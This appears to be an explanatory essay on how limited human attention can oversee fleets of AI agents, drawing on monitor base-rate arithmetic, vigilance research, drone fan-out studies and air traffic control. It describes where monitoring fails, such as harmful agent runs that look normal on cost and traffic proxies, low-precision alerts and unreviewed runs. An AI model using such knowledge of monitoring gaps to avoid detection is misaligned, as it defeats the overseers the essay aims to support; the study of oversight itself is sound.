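# Monitoring many concurrent AI agents with limited human attention

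## Why one person cannot watch every agent

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser. To fix a bug or compile a market report, for example, it takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next action, until it finishes the task or stops. A run is one agent's work on one task from start to finish. A transcript is the full record of a run, including the agent's written reasoning, its actions and their results. An operator is the person who supervises agents and can step in, and a fleet is all the agents that one operator or team is responsible for at the same time.

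Operators read transcripts because there is often no other way to find out what an agent did. Foster (2026) explains this in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* by comparing agents with ordinary programs. A programmer fixes a program's behaviour in advance, so a colleague can inspect it before it runs. An agent works out its plan during the run, from a goal that may be loosely worded, so there is no plan to inspect beforehand. Failures are also harder to locate, because a run can go wrong through a series of decisions that each look reasonable, with no single faulty line.

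Reading every transcript works well for a handful of runs. If a careful reader needs ten minutes per transcript, five runs take less than an hour and 48 fill an eight-hour day. At that rate, a fleet that makes 20,000 runs a day would need about 3,300 hours of reading a day, or about 417 full-time readers. Starting another thousand runs takes one command and some money, but the number of available readers hardly changes. Foster concludes that with hundreds of agents, oversight becomes a problem of allocating attention, in which somebody has to decide which agents get scrutiny and which get none.

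### Before, during or after the action

An operator can require agents to get approval before they act. The agent proposes a step, such as running a command or sending an email, and waits for a response. Approval can prevent harm that a later review could only discover. It also takes a lot of the operator's time, because the number of requests grows with the number of actions and not just the number of runs. If each of 20,000 daily runs needed five approvals and each approval took five seconds, they would take about 139 hours a day, and agents would sit idle whenever the operator was away. Operators therefore require approval only for certain kinds of action, or first send requests to an automated reviewer, a model that allows a proposed action, blocks it or refers it to a person. Irreversible actions are the obvious ones to reserve for human approval, and Foster argues that agents should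 need stronger justification for them than for actions they can undo.

The second option is to watch live. The operator keeps the current runs in view, typically on a dashboard, and intervenes when something looks wrong. One person can keep only a limited number of agents working effectively this way, a limit that researchers on uncrewed vehicles call fan-out. Past a few agents, the screen cannot show their reasoning. It shows a summary or behavioural proxies, which are easily collected measurements that the operator takes as signs of what an agent is doing, such as money spent, network traffic or the number of tokens used (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). An agent that does harm at normal cost and speed looks fine by these measurements.

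That leaves reviewing transcripts afterwards, and the operator needs a way to choose which ones to read. The simplest is random sampling, which gives an unbiased estimate of how often common faults occur. If one run in ten ignores its instructions, 48 randomly chosen transcripts will show it. But random sampling is close to useless for rare events. If 4 runs in 20,000 are harmful, a person who reads 48 random transcripts a day will find one about every 104 days.

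Instead of sampling runs, people can have software examine all of them. This monitor, often a language model, raises an alert when a run may need human attention. People then triage the alerts, deciding which to look at first and which to leave, and escalate the serious ones to someone with more expertise or the authority to stop the activity. The monitor may check an action seconds after it happens, if it works on runs still in progress, or not until the next morning.

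### The arithmetic of rare events

How much a monitor helps depends on four quantities. The base rate is the share of all runs that are truly harmful. Recall is the share of harmful runs that raise an alert, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs that do. Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be real problems. Developers can measure recall and the false-positive rate on test cases before anyone uses the monitor. They cannot measure precision that way, because precision depends on how common harm is in the fleet where the monitor ends up. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, gives the connection. With base rate $b$, recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$:

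$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

When harm is rare, $b$ is tiny and $1-b$ is almost one, so the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless $f$ is tiny too. People tend to overlook this. The usual example is a medical test that is 99% accurate for both the sick and the healthy. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

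Stefan Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied the argument to software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. He imagined a small site with a few dozen machines, one security officer with other duties, and a million log records a day, including two intrusions that each touch ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events, two of which are intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, the officer gets about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so precision falls to about 2%. Precision depends much less on recall, falling only from 66% to 58% when recall drops from 100% to 70% at the stricter false-positive rate.

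Several of the detectors Axelsson reviewed had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high for this site, though a few came close to the target. The formula does not depend on the intrusion figures, which Axelsson acknowledged were assumptions, or on the officer's assumed tolerance for false alarms, for which the only evidence came from places like power stations and paper mills.

The same calculation applies to agents. In an illustrative fleet that makes 20,000 runs a day, 4 are harmful, a base rate of 0.02%. The monitor has 90% recall, so it flags 3.6 of the 4 on average. Its false-positive rate is 1%, so it also flags about 200 of the 19,996 harmless runs. The reviewers therefore get about 204 alerts, of which about 1.8% are correct. At ten minutes each, the alerts take 34 hours to review. With eight hours available, the reviewers get through 48 alerts. If the alerts arrive in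 no useful order, those 48 include an average of 0.85 harmful runs out of the 3.6 the monitor flagged.

If the false-positive rate drops to 0.1% and everything else stays the same, the monitor raises about 24 alerts with a precision of about 15%, and the reviewers can check all of them in four hours. The table also includes a third monitor with much lower recall.

| Monitor | Alerts a day | Precision | Hours to review them all | Harmful runs reached in 8 hours |
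|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% recall, 1% false positives | 204 | 1.8% | 34 | 0.85 |
| 90% recall, 0.1% false positives | 24 | 15% | 4 | 3.6 |
| 50% recall, 0.1% false positives | 22 | 9% | 4 | 2.0 |

The third monitor misses half of all harmful runs, but with eight hours of review, people using it find more than twice as many harmful runs as people using the first. A team that compared the two by recall alone, without considering its reviewers' hours, would wrongly pick the first.

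A transcript flagged at 1.8% precision is still about 88 times as likely to contain a real problem as one picked at random, so even the first monitor is worth having. The assumption that alerts come "in no useful order" is also pessimistic, because many monitors produce a score and reviewers can start with the highest. This has the same effect as raising the alert threshold until reviewers can get through the alerts in a day, which, as Axelsson describes, lowers both the false-positive rate and recall. A team can also run a second, more expensive check on the 204 alerts alone. If it clears nine in ten of the false alarms and keeps the real ones, the results in the first row of the table improve to those in the second.

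The problem gets worse if the monitor scores every action separately instead of scoring whole runs. If it has a false-positive rate of 0.1% per action, a run has 100 actions, and the errors are independent, about 9.5% of harmless runs will raise at least one alert, or roughly 1,900 runs a day. A false-positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies to actions or runs. Growth also adds to the workload. If the fleet becomes ten times larger and the base rate stays the same, the better monitor keeps its 15% precision but raises 236 alerts, which take 39 hours to review. Axelsson expected growth to be even harder to handle in computer networks, because faster machines would produce ever more records without a matching rise in attacks, which would lower the base rate.

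The monitor also misses some harmful runs. In the example it misses 0.4 a day, or two every five days, among nearly 19,800 runs that nobody opens. Where one bad run can do serious damage, the number of missed runs matters more than their share. Axelsson was not concerned about the corresponding figure for intrusions, since almost every event without an alarm is harmless. The same is true of the agents, with 99.998% of unflagged runs harmless, but 99.98% of all runs were harmless before anyone installed a monitor. Sampling will not reveal the number of missed runs either, because a person reading 48 unflagged transcripts a day would need close to three years, on average, to find one. In practice a team estimates its monitor's recall by testing it on runs already known to be harmful, and has to assume that real harmful runs resemble the test runs.

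### The person reading the alerts

The arithmetic so far assumes that a reviewer recognises every harmful run they review, which laboratory research since the 1940s gives reason to doubt.

During the Second World War, British airborne observers searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more and more of the blips on their radar screens as a flight wore on, despite long training and strong reasons to pay attention. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (2022) describes the resulting "Clock Test". Participants watched a pointer move around a plain white surface, one step every second, and reported when it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or once in every hundred movements. Detection dropped after the first half hour and stayed low for the rest of the session. A half-hour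 break fully restored it, and a telephone message urging the participant to try harder did so temporarily. Telling people when to expect more signals had no effect.

Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement, and many later experiments have confirmed it. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter of the book *Workload Transition*, puts the decline at about 10 percent after 30 minutes, with a slower decline after that, though Shalev calls it drastic. According to the chapter, the decline often comes from people growing more reluctant to report signals, not from seeing them less well, perhaps because they have learned how seldom signals come. The evidence on watching several displays at once, which is closer to watching an agent dashboard, is mixed. In one experiment with three displays, the decline began with the first signal. Other experiments, with 6 to 36 sources,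 found little or no decline over several hours, but their participants missed signals throughout.

People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. In a study published in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered images, roughly as airport baggage screeners do. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Real alerts are nearly as rare for the first monitor in the table, at about one in 57. Low precision may therefore waste the operator's hours and also lead reviewers to clear harmful runs they have opened. If reviewers missed 30% of the harmful runs they opened, the 0.85 would drop to 0.6.

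Whether the result carries over to transcripts depends on why people miss rare targets, and researchers disagree about that. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), suspected that people were responding too quickly. They repeated the experiment with 20 people and let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer. Without the key, misses rose from 10% to 31% as targets became rare. With it, they rose from 4% to 10%, a difference too small to be statistically reliable in a group of ten. Many searchers had evidently noticed the target but answered "absent" out of habit. If this explanation is right, an undo button solves much of the problem, but it doesn't help an operator who has just approved an irreversible command.

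Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) give a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls and asked them, after a quarter of the searches, whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. However, the study relied on people's own reports of their attention, and the rare targets still appeared in 10% of trials, which is not very rare. If the explanation holds, reviewers need shorter and more varied work, and an undo button would not help much.

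All of these searches took seconds. Reading a transcript takes minutes, which is more like reading an X-ray, and studies of radiologists have had mixed results. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large radiology study from 2003 that found no significant effect of rarity on accuracy. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites later work in which trained radiologists and US airport screeners missed more targets when targets were rare, and calls the effect stubborn. A fair guess is that rarity causes more misses in quick approvals than in slow reviews, but the experiments tested neither.

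Software meant to relieve the supervisor brings problems of its own. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on two of them. Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Automation bias means substituting its output for one's own judgement, and so missing what it fails to flag and accepting what it flags wrongly. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention, as happens to almost anyone who supervises a fleet of agents. Operators learn to ignore a monitor that raises too many false alarms, a problem security teams call alert fatigue. But when a monitor is nearly always right, they stop looking at the runs it passes, including the two or so a week that it should have stopped.

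## One operator and many uncrewed vehicles

In the mid-2000s, each of the US military's Predator drones, a type of unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV), needed a crew of two. The Department of Defense wanted one person to run several aircraft instead (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, 2007). Robotics researchers hoped to do the same with robots on the ground. The maximum number of vehicles one operator can run, called fan-out, depends on how long a vehicle works well without attention and how long the operator must attend to it once it stops working well. Researchers combined these two times in a formula for fan-out.

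### Neglect time and interaction time

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich of Brigham Young University set out the formula in 2003, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. Suppose an operator sends a robot off in some direction and turns to something else. The robot makes good progress for a while, then meets a tree, drifts off course or runs out of instructions. Its neglect time runs from the operator's last attention until its performance drops below the minimum the operator will accept. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to bring it back above that minimum. (Olsen and Goodrich preferred to speak of "interaction effort", since nobody can see when a person starts thinking about a robot, but later researchers mostly measure it in seconds or minutes.)

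A robot with neglect time $NT$ and interaction time $IT$ takes up a share $IT/(NT+IT)$ of the operator's time. Fan-out is the inverse of that share:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT + IT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

If a vehicle runs for 12 minutes unattended and then needs 3 minutes of help, the fan-out is 12/3 + 1 = 5. After helping one vehicle, the operator has 12 minutes before it needs help again, which is just enough time to help four others. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) used the same reasoning in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* to work out how much time a robot leaves its operator for more robots or other work.

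Doubling the neglect time in this example raises the fan-out to 9, and so does halving the interaction time. But a longer neglect time isn't always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so the operator can ignore it for longer, but it gets less done. A cleverer robot may also need more elaborate instructions, and if these take long enough to write, the operator ends up with less free time than before. Someone who spends half an hour briefing an AI agent on a twenty-minute task has the same problem. Neglect time also depends on the terrain, and is shorter where there are more obstacles.

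Interaction time includes the time an operator spends choosing which robot to help, working out what has happened to it, deciding what it should do and translating that decision into commands. Olsen and Goodrich thought that working out the robot's situation was probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots. They also expected both this step and choosing the robot to take longer in larger fleets. If so, an interaction time measured with two robots is too short to use in a calculation for ten.

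Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring fan-out directly. They can add robots until the team's performance stops improving, or give the operator too many robots and count how many are working acceptably at any moment. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood used such measurements to solve the formula for interaction effort. Both methods leave out robots that are switched on but making no progress. The number of agent sessions a programmer has open is a poor guide to fan-out because it can include sessions that are similarly stalled.

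### Three kinds of waiting

The operator with five vehicles is busy every minute, and the arrangement works only if each vehicle needs help just as the operator finishes with the previous one. Otherwise, vehicles have to wait, and Cummings and Mitchell (2008) corrected the formula to account for this in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*.

A vehicle may wait during the interaction itself, while the operator works out what to do about it. It may wait in a queue, because the operator is busy with another vehicle. Or it may wait because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. Interaction time already includes the wait during the interaction, so the correction adds only the queueing and the unnoticed time, together called $WT$:

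$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

With 2 minutes of waiting, the number of vehicles falls from five to 12/(3 + 2) + 1 = 3.4, or three in practice. Each vehicle is below standard for 5 minutes in every 17, so a fleet of 3.4 has one vehicle below standard on average. Cummings and Mitchell describe the result as an upper limit, not a forecast of how many vehicles a given person could manage.

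In an experiment to measure the waits, 12 people, most of them with military training, supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. The drones mostly flew themselves. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a new plan and one with 13. The average wait was 81.5 seconds during interactions, 35.0 seconds in the queue, and 263.7 seconds for problems the operator had not noticed. Waits for unnoticed problems made up 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one.

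Cummings and Mitchell counted a wait as unnoticed only if a drone needed help while the operator was doing nothing else. Most of the delay therefore came when the operator appeared to have time to help, although someone studying the screen without clicking would also have looked idle. Adding the waits to the formula lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on which of four scheduling displays the operator used. The reduction was 36% with the most automated display, in which the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

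Another version highlighted busy periods in the next quarter of an hour and suggested ways to spread the work. The operators became absorbed in adjusting the schedule, sometimes creating a new conflict when they fixed an old one, and long queues of problems built up late in the session. According to the corrected formula, they could not handle even the four drones they had. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the result is a useful warning about dashboards that give a supervisor something to optimise.

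### Where performance fell

Cummings also studied much larger fleets. The US Navy's newest Tomahawk missile could accept a new target in flight, so somebody had to watch the missiles and redirect them when the battle changed. In an experiment published in 2007, Cummings and Guerlain had 42 Navy personnel do this in a simulator with 8, 12 or 16 missiles, while handling secondary tasks of varying difficulty. They worked with two screens, one with a map of missiles and targets, and the other with a table of which missiles could still reach which targets and a chat window for messages and questions from superiors.

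Participants coped with 12 missiles. With 16, they did significantly worse on all three measures of performance and had a poorer grasp of the situation. The experiment also supported a rule of thumb from earlier work that performance deteriorates once an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time. By that rule, the operator in the five-vehicle example is too busy. Ignoring waits, four vehicles would keep that operator busy 80% of the time and three would take 60%, so the limit under this rule is three vehicles, much as it was with the corrected formula.

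Part of the difficulty came from the chat window. *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) reports that many participants answered questions there before dealing with an urgent change of target, even though the instructors had told them repeatedly that answering questions was their least important task. Those who were still answering ten seconds after such a change came up tended to score lower overall. The correlation was modest, at −0.29, and Cummings looked for it only after noticing the behaviour. The behaviour suggests that the order in which people deal with alerts depends on how the alerts arrive as well as on how much they matter.

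Twelve is a high figure for this kind of research. When Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared the simulator studies available in 2007, they found that an operator could control at most one or two drones when doing much of the navigation or mission management unaided, four or five when software proposed actions for the operator to approve, and eight to twelve when software did all the navigating. The comparison is rough, because the researchers assigned the levels of automation afterwards and most of the studies had relied on expert observers to judge whether control was acceptable. The missiles were also an easy case in one respect, because they flew one way at high speed and the operator only had to choose their targets.

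More automation also makes automation bias more likely. In one of the studies, operators grew so used to sensible proposals from their drones that they approved more attacks on things that were not targets. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues see the same bias in the Iraq war, when US Patriot crews had about 15 seconds to veto the system's decision to fire. The missiles brought down a British and an American aircraft and killed three people. Confusing displays and poor training also contributed. A fan-out figure that counts only how many vehicles keep moving would not reflect errors like these.

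### One commander and a hundred robots

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested far larger fleets in its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme. Teams sent drones and small ground vehicles through mock towns to gather information, deal with simulated enemies and find a target. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer with an emphatic yes, based on one team's final exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021. On the main days, the team had between 81 and 93 real vehicles available, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones.

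The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and gave orders to groups of vehicles. For an order such as surveying a building, software picked suitable vehicles nearby, planned their routes and steered them. Adams, in an article from Oregon State University, likened the job to that of an American football quarterback, who picks a play and makes small adjustments to it. On the busiest day, the opening plan for the whole swarm had eight such orders. Measured by the number of separate activities to follow, rather than by the 100 vehicles, the commander's task was closer to that of the missile operators.

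Sensors recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and an algorithm used the readings to estimate workload every five seconds, on a scale where 60 or more meant overload. Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 estimates (about 3%) indicated overload. The overload estimates came in clusters. On a day when visitors were watching and the team tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible, they made up 16% of the estimates in the first 35 minutes.

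The worst moments that day came more from finding out what had happened than from giving orders. Workload peaked seven minutes in, when the commander was trying to tell which vehicles were still stuck over the launch area, and whether those flying back had finished their jobs or been disabled by simulated enemies. The longest continuous overload lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds. It came after the visitors had left, as the commander tried to work out how many vehicles were still active and how many needed new batteries. Olsen and Goodrich had expected the work of understanding a robot's situation to limit fan-out, and here the commander had to do that work for a whole swarm.

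The 3% figure is unreliable. The headset had no eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload with an average from a model of a different task, although one of the two commanders rated vision as the largest part of his or her workload. The noise meter also failed repeatedly. Stress probably pushed some estimates too high, because it raises heart rate and breathing rate even in someone who is standing still. Both commanders had helped to develop the system and had known it for four years, so their results are a poor guide to how a newly trained operator would do.

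Other people also did much of the work that the vehicles required. The drones' batteries lasted 10 to 20 minutes, so 80 drones flying continuously would need between four and eight battery changes a minute. Team members on the ground changed the batteries, and others watched for safety or ran the software that passed on the commander's orders. Any claim that one person runs hundreds of AI agents raises the similar question of who fixes the broken test environments and reviews the finished work.

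### When the assumptions fail

The fan-out formula treats vehicles as independent, but in the OFFSET exercise one vehicle's trouble often affected others. When many vehicles launched at once, they blocked each other's paths. On one windy day the wireless network failed repeatedly for an hour and a half, and each time the team restarted it, they also had to restart every vehicle. If all five vehicles in the earlier example stop together, the operator needs 15 minutes to help them all, and the last one waits 12 minutes for its turn. Robotaxi companies also have to staff for such surges. AI agents that depend on the same server or model can fail together too.

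Variation causes queues even among independent vehicles. Suppose that neglect and interaction times still average 12 and 3 minutes but vary randomly, following the exponential distribution standard in queueing theory. In a fleet of five, each problem then waits an average of 3.7 minutes, even though the operator is idle a fifth of the time. In a fleet of three, the average wait is 1.4 minutes. The corrected formula gives a fan-out of 2.8 with the wait from the fleet of five, and 3.7 with the wait from the fleet of three. Because waiting time depends on fleet size, a team cannot use a measurement from a small trial to plan a much larger fleet. Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting times with only four drones.

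People supervising AI agents can't assume that a problem will be obvious. A robot that stops in front of a rock plainly needs help, but Olsen and Goodrich also describe one that is closing in on its target at good speed while heading into a dead end. Judged by its progress towards the target, this robot is doing well. In their experiments, people often spotted such mistakes and stepped in before the robot detected anything wrong, but they could only do so if they were watching it.

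A silent failure of this kind makes neglect time look longer than it is. For example, a vehicle might work properly for 12 minutes, then go wrong without anyone noticing for another 18, and then take the operator 3 minutes to fix. If the operator's log runs from the last instruction to the first visible problem, it will show a neglect time of 30 minutes, which gives a fan-out of 11. The true neglect time is 12 minutes and the other 18 are waiting time, so the corrected formula gives 12/(3 + 18) + 1, or about 1.6. A manager who relies on the logged figure will add vehicles. Each vehicle then gets fewer glances, silent failures last longer, and the recorded neglect time rises again.

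Cummings and Mitchell could measure how long drones waited unnoticed because their simulator recorded when each one got into trouble. Operators of real fleets seldom have such a record, and an AI agent's mistake may not appear in any log until someone checks the finished work. A team can roughly estimate this delay by planting known faults and timing how long operators take to find them.

Software that directs the operator to whichever vehicle seems to need help most would shorten many of these waits. Olsen and Goodrich warn that if the software measures need poorly, it can do worse than showing each vehicle in turn. Their example is security cameras that call the guard's attention to movement, so that in a windstorm the guard watches trees waving in the car park.

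## Air traffic control: limiting the load before it arrives

Researchers can find the limits of fan-out by giving an operator more simulated vehicles until performance drops, but nobody can test a controller that way with real airliners. So air traffic organisations estimate beforehand how many aircraft a controller can handle, forecast the traffic, and delay or divert flights when the forecast exceeds that estimate.

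Air traffic control centres divide the airspace into sectors, each with its own controller or small team. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), on a mid-air collision investigated by Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), describes how this worked at the control centre in Zurich. A sector normally had two controllers, one to talk to the pilots and keep aircraft apart, and one to plan ahead and look for routes that would cross. At night, when there was less traffic, the centre merged its sectors into one. When traffic builds up, centres split a sector so that each controller has fewer aircraft.

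Each aircraft passes from one controller to the next by a fixed procedure. In Zurich, a paper strip with the flight's route and expected times was ready about 20 minutes before the aircraft arrived. The controller handing over the aircraft had to make sure it was far enough from other traffic at the boundary, and then told the crew to switch to the next controller's radio frequency. The crew called in, and the new controller assigned an identification code that also appeared on the previous controller's radar screen. The new controller was responsible for the aircraft from then on.

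### From crossing time to threshold

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives every sector a number called the Monitor Alert Parameter. Software alerts the centre's staff when forecast traffic exceeds this number. The staff then take a closer look, and may allow more aircraft than the number if they judge that the controllers can cope.

From 1995 until 2018, the number came from the average time that aircraft spent in the sector. Hanson, Gulding and Afshar (2016), in *Analyzing the Operational Capacity Effects of the Monitor Alert Parameter*, explain the reasoning. The FAA assumed that each aircraft takes up 36 seconds, or 0.6 minutes, of a controller's time, so the number of aircraft a controller can handle at once is

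$$\text{threshold} = \frac{\text{average minutes in the sector}}{0.6}$$

The FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014) lists the rounded results in a table. An average crossing time of 3 minutes gives a threshold of 5 aircraft, 6 minutes gives 10, and 11 minutes or more gives the maximum of 18. Local staff could raise or lower the threshold by up to three aircraft, or by more if the centre's traffic managers and representatives of the controllers' area agreed.

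In Sector 4 of the Miami centre, for example, Hanson and colleagues counted 1,002 flights over five weekdays in October 2015, with an average crossing time of 9.93 minutes. Dividing that time by 0.6 gives 16.5 aircraft. The table, which lists only whole minutes, gives 17 for a ten-minute crossing. The centre had set the threshold at 14.

The formula is the fan-out formula with no allowance for waiting. Taken literally, it means the controller is busy every second when traffic reaches the threshold. Even Miami's 14 aircraft would fill about 85% of the controller's time, and the rule of thumb from the missile experiments is that performance starts to suffer at 70%.

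The FAA's *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* (2018) replaced the table with a model of controllers' workload, because crossing time did not reflect how complex a sector's traffic was and the old method did not cover sectors that centres often combined. The current rules, in *Section 9. Monitor Alert Parameter* of the FAA's manual, contain neither a table nor a formula. The national model sets the baseline, which local staff can still adjust.

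The FAA developed the new method with MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. According to the National Academies, MITRE was already working in the early 2000s on a model that estimates sector capacity from the tasks controllers must perform. *Workload-Based Capacity for Air Traffic Management* describes how MITRE checked such a model in the field and the laboratory, to see how much of controllers' work it covered and to adjust the times it assigned. The method still gives each sector a single number, but a sector full of merging traffic no longer gets the same number as a quiet one with the same crossing time.

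### When the forecast exceeds the threshold

The forecasting software works from the flight plans that airlines file, or from a flight's usual pattern if there is no plan yet. It marks each period green, yellow if traffic approaches the threshold, or red if traffic exceeds it. Traffic managers at each centre must look at least an hour ahead, and the FAA recommends an hour and a half to two and a half hours. For a red alert, they work out the likely effect and send the affected area a recommendation. They pass on a yellow alert only if they conclude that abnormal conditions will make the sector less efficient.

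The staff often accept a short peak. The FAA's 2014 guidance was to act about an hour ahead, mainly on overloads lasting more than five minutes. According to *New Ways of Looking at Sector Demand and Sector Alerts* (2011), however, the software issued an alert for a whole 15-minute period if the forecast exceeded the threshold for a single minute, although one busy minute is a poor guide to a controller's workload over the full period.

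For a longer overload, the centre can split the sector or assign another controller to it. If that is not enough, traffic managers limit the traffic entering the sector so that its controllers don't have too much to do. They can require more distance between aircraft heading for the sector, send some flights around it, or hold flights on the ground at departure airports hundreds of miles away.

The centre keeps a log of red alerts for 45 days. If the same sector overloads at the same time every day, the FAA requires further analysis, which may lead the centre to redraw the sector or spread the traffic out. A problem the centre cannot solve goes to a regional office, which has 60 days to send a draft plan to the national command centre.

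Hanson and colleagues wanted to know how much delay the thresholds caused, but they couldn't work it out because the FAA did not archive its forecasts, and records of where aircraft actually flew don't show the overloads that managers prevented. A team that holds back agents because of a forecast will have the same problem unless it saves the forecast.

### Why counting aircraft misleads

The old formula allowed 36 seconds for each aircraft, but ten aircraft in two streams that have to merge need much more from a controller than ten flying in the same direction at constant heights. In *Applications of a Macroscopic Model for En Route Sector Capacity*, Welch, Andrews and colleagues (2008) made the related criticism that the thresholds accounted only for the work of coordinating with neighbouring sectors.

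The Miami centre's own adjustments suggest how large the error could be. The table compares the formula's values with the thresholds used in four of the centre's sectors.

| Miami sector | Average crossing (minutes) | Median crossing (minutes) | Threshold by formula | Threshold in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.5 | 10.4 | 18 (the maximum) | 10 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 5.0 | 16.5 | 14 |
| 43 | 24.6 | 25.6 | 18 (the maximum) | 19 |
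| 46 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 10.6 | 15 |

The people who ran sectors 3 and 46 thought sector 46 could take more aircraft, although the formula gave sector 3 a much higher capacity. Crossing times varied enormously in sector 3, while flights through sector 46 were short and uniform. Hanson and colleagues take the variation as a sign of complicated traffic, but they inferred this explanation from the pattern and did not know Miami's actual reasons.

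Half the flights in sector 4 left within five minutes, and using that median in the formula instead of the average would have cut the threshold from 16.5 aircraft to about 8. The average also varied by week, so choosing a different week from the same autumn changed a sector's calculated threshold by 1.9 aircraft on average, and by as much as 4.6.

Capacity also changes during the day, for example when thunderstorms close part of a sector. The FAA lets staff adjust the threshold for this, but traffic managers told Hanson and colleagues that they often lowered it in their heads without entering the new value, so the software kept comparing traffic with the old one. Capacity also depends on the controller. According to an answer given at an International Civil Aviation Organization workshop (ICAO, 2025), most capacity models assume a controller of average experience, and supervisors, who know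 their staff, make allowances on the day.

### Conflict alerts and crying wolf

Limiting the number of aircraft doesn't stop two of them from converging, so controllers also have software that warns them of conflicts. It projects the aircraft's paths a short way ahead and raises an alert if two will pass too close together. At Zurich, the visual alert was set to appear two minutes before the aircraft would come too close.

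Many of these alerts are false because the software tracks where an aircraft is heading but often has no data on what its crew is about to do. An aircraft climbing towards another may be about to level off safely below it, as the controller has instructed. Waiting to be sure would prevent many false alerts but leave too little time to act on the true ones. Real conflicts are also rare, so even accurate software can produce more false alerts than true ones.

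Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai estimated in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (2008) that 62% of conflict alerts at US en-route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, were nuisances, as were 44% of those at facilities handling traffic near airports. They based the estimates on how long alerts lasted and on whether and when controllers responded. The estimates are therefore hard to use for judging whether controllers ignore real warnings, because a missing response may itself have helped classify an alert as a nuisance.

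*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) addressed that question more directly. The study used radar tracks around 497 alerts at five US facilities to establish whether each alert was true or false, whether an aircraft changed course or height in response, how quickly it did so, and whether the aircraft ended up closer together than the rules allow. Overall, 47% of the alerts were false.

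Wickens and colleagues found that facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed or late responses to true ones. If false alerts taught people to ignore warnings, those facilities should have had more. The study also found no link between false alerts and losses of separation. Controllers had often begun to act before the alert appeared.

A comparison of only five facilities could miss a moderate effect, and it cannot show what happens at much higher rates. At one West African centre, experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from an 11-month period and judged 313 of them false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024). When more than 99% of alerts are false, controllers have almost no reason to check them.

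Laboratory results also differ from those from the field study by Wickens and colleagues. In an experiment by Wickens and Colcombe (2007), *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a task resembling flying while an alert warned them of nearby traffic. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied less and did better at the flying task, presumably because they gave the alerts less attention.

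The difference is probably because controllers watch the traffic anyway. They usually know about a conflict before the software does, and can check an alert with a glance at the radar screen. The students had another task. Most people who supervise AI agents are more like the students, because they are not following the run when an alert arrives and may have to read for ten minutes to find out whether it is true. The controllers' resistance to false alerts is therefore weak evidence that agent operators would cope with a 47% false-alert rate, let alone the 98% of the first monitor in the opening example.

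### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

Late that evening, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo aircraft bound for Brussels collided near the German town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board. Both planes were under the control of the Zurich centre, where one controller was handling three aircraft, fewer than the lowest threshold in the old American table.

Two controllers were on the night shift. At about 21:15 (Coordinated Universal Time), one had gone to rest in a lounge out of earshot. Controllers usually did this once traffic thinned out, and management had tolerated it for years. Zurich's rules for working with one controller by day required a supervisor to keep checking the load and help to be available in time. At night, the remaining controller also did some of the supervisor's job.

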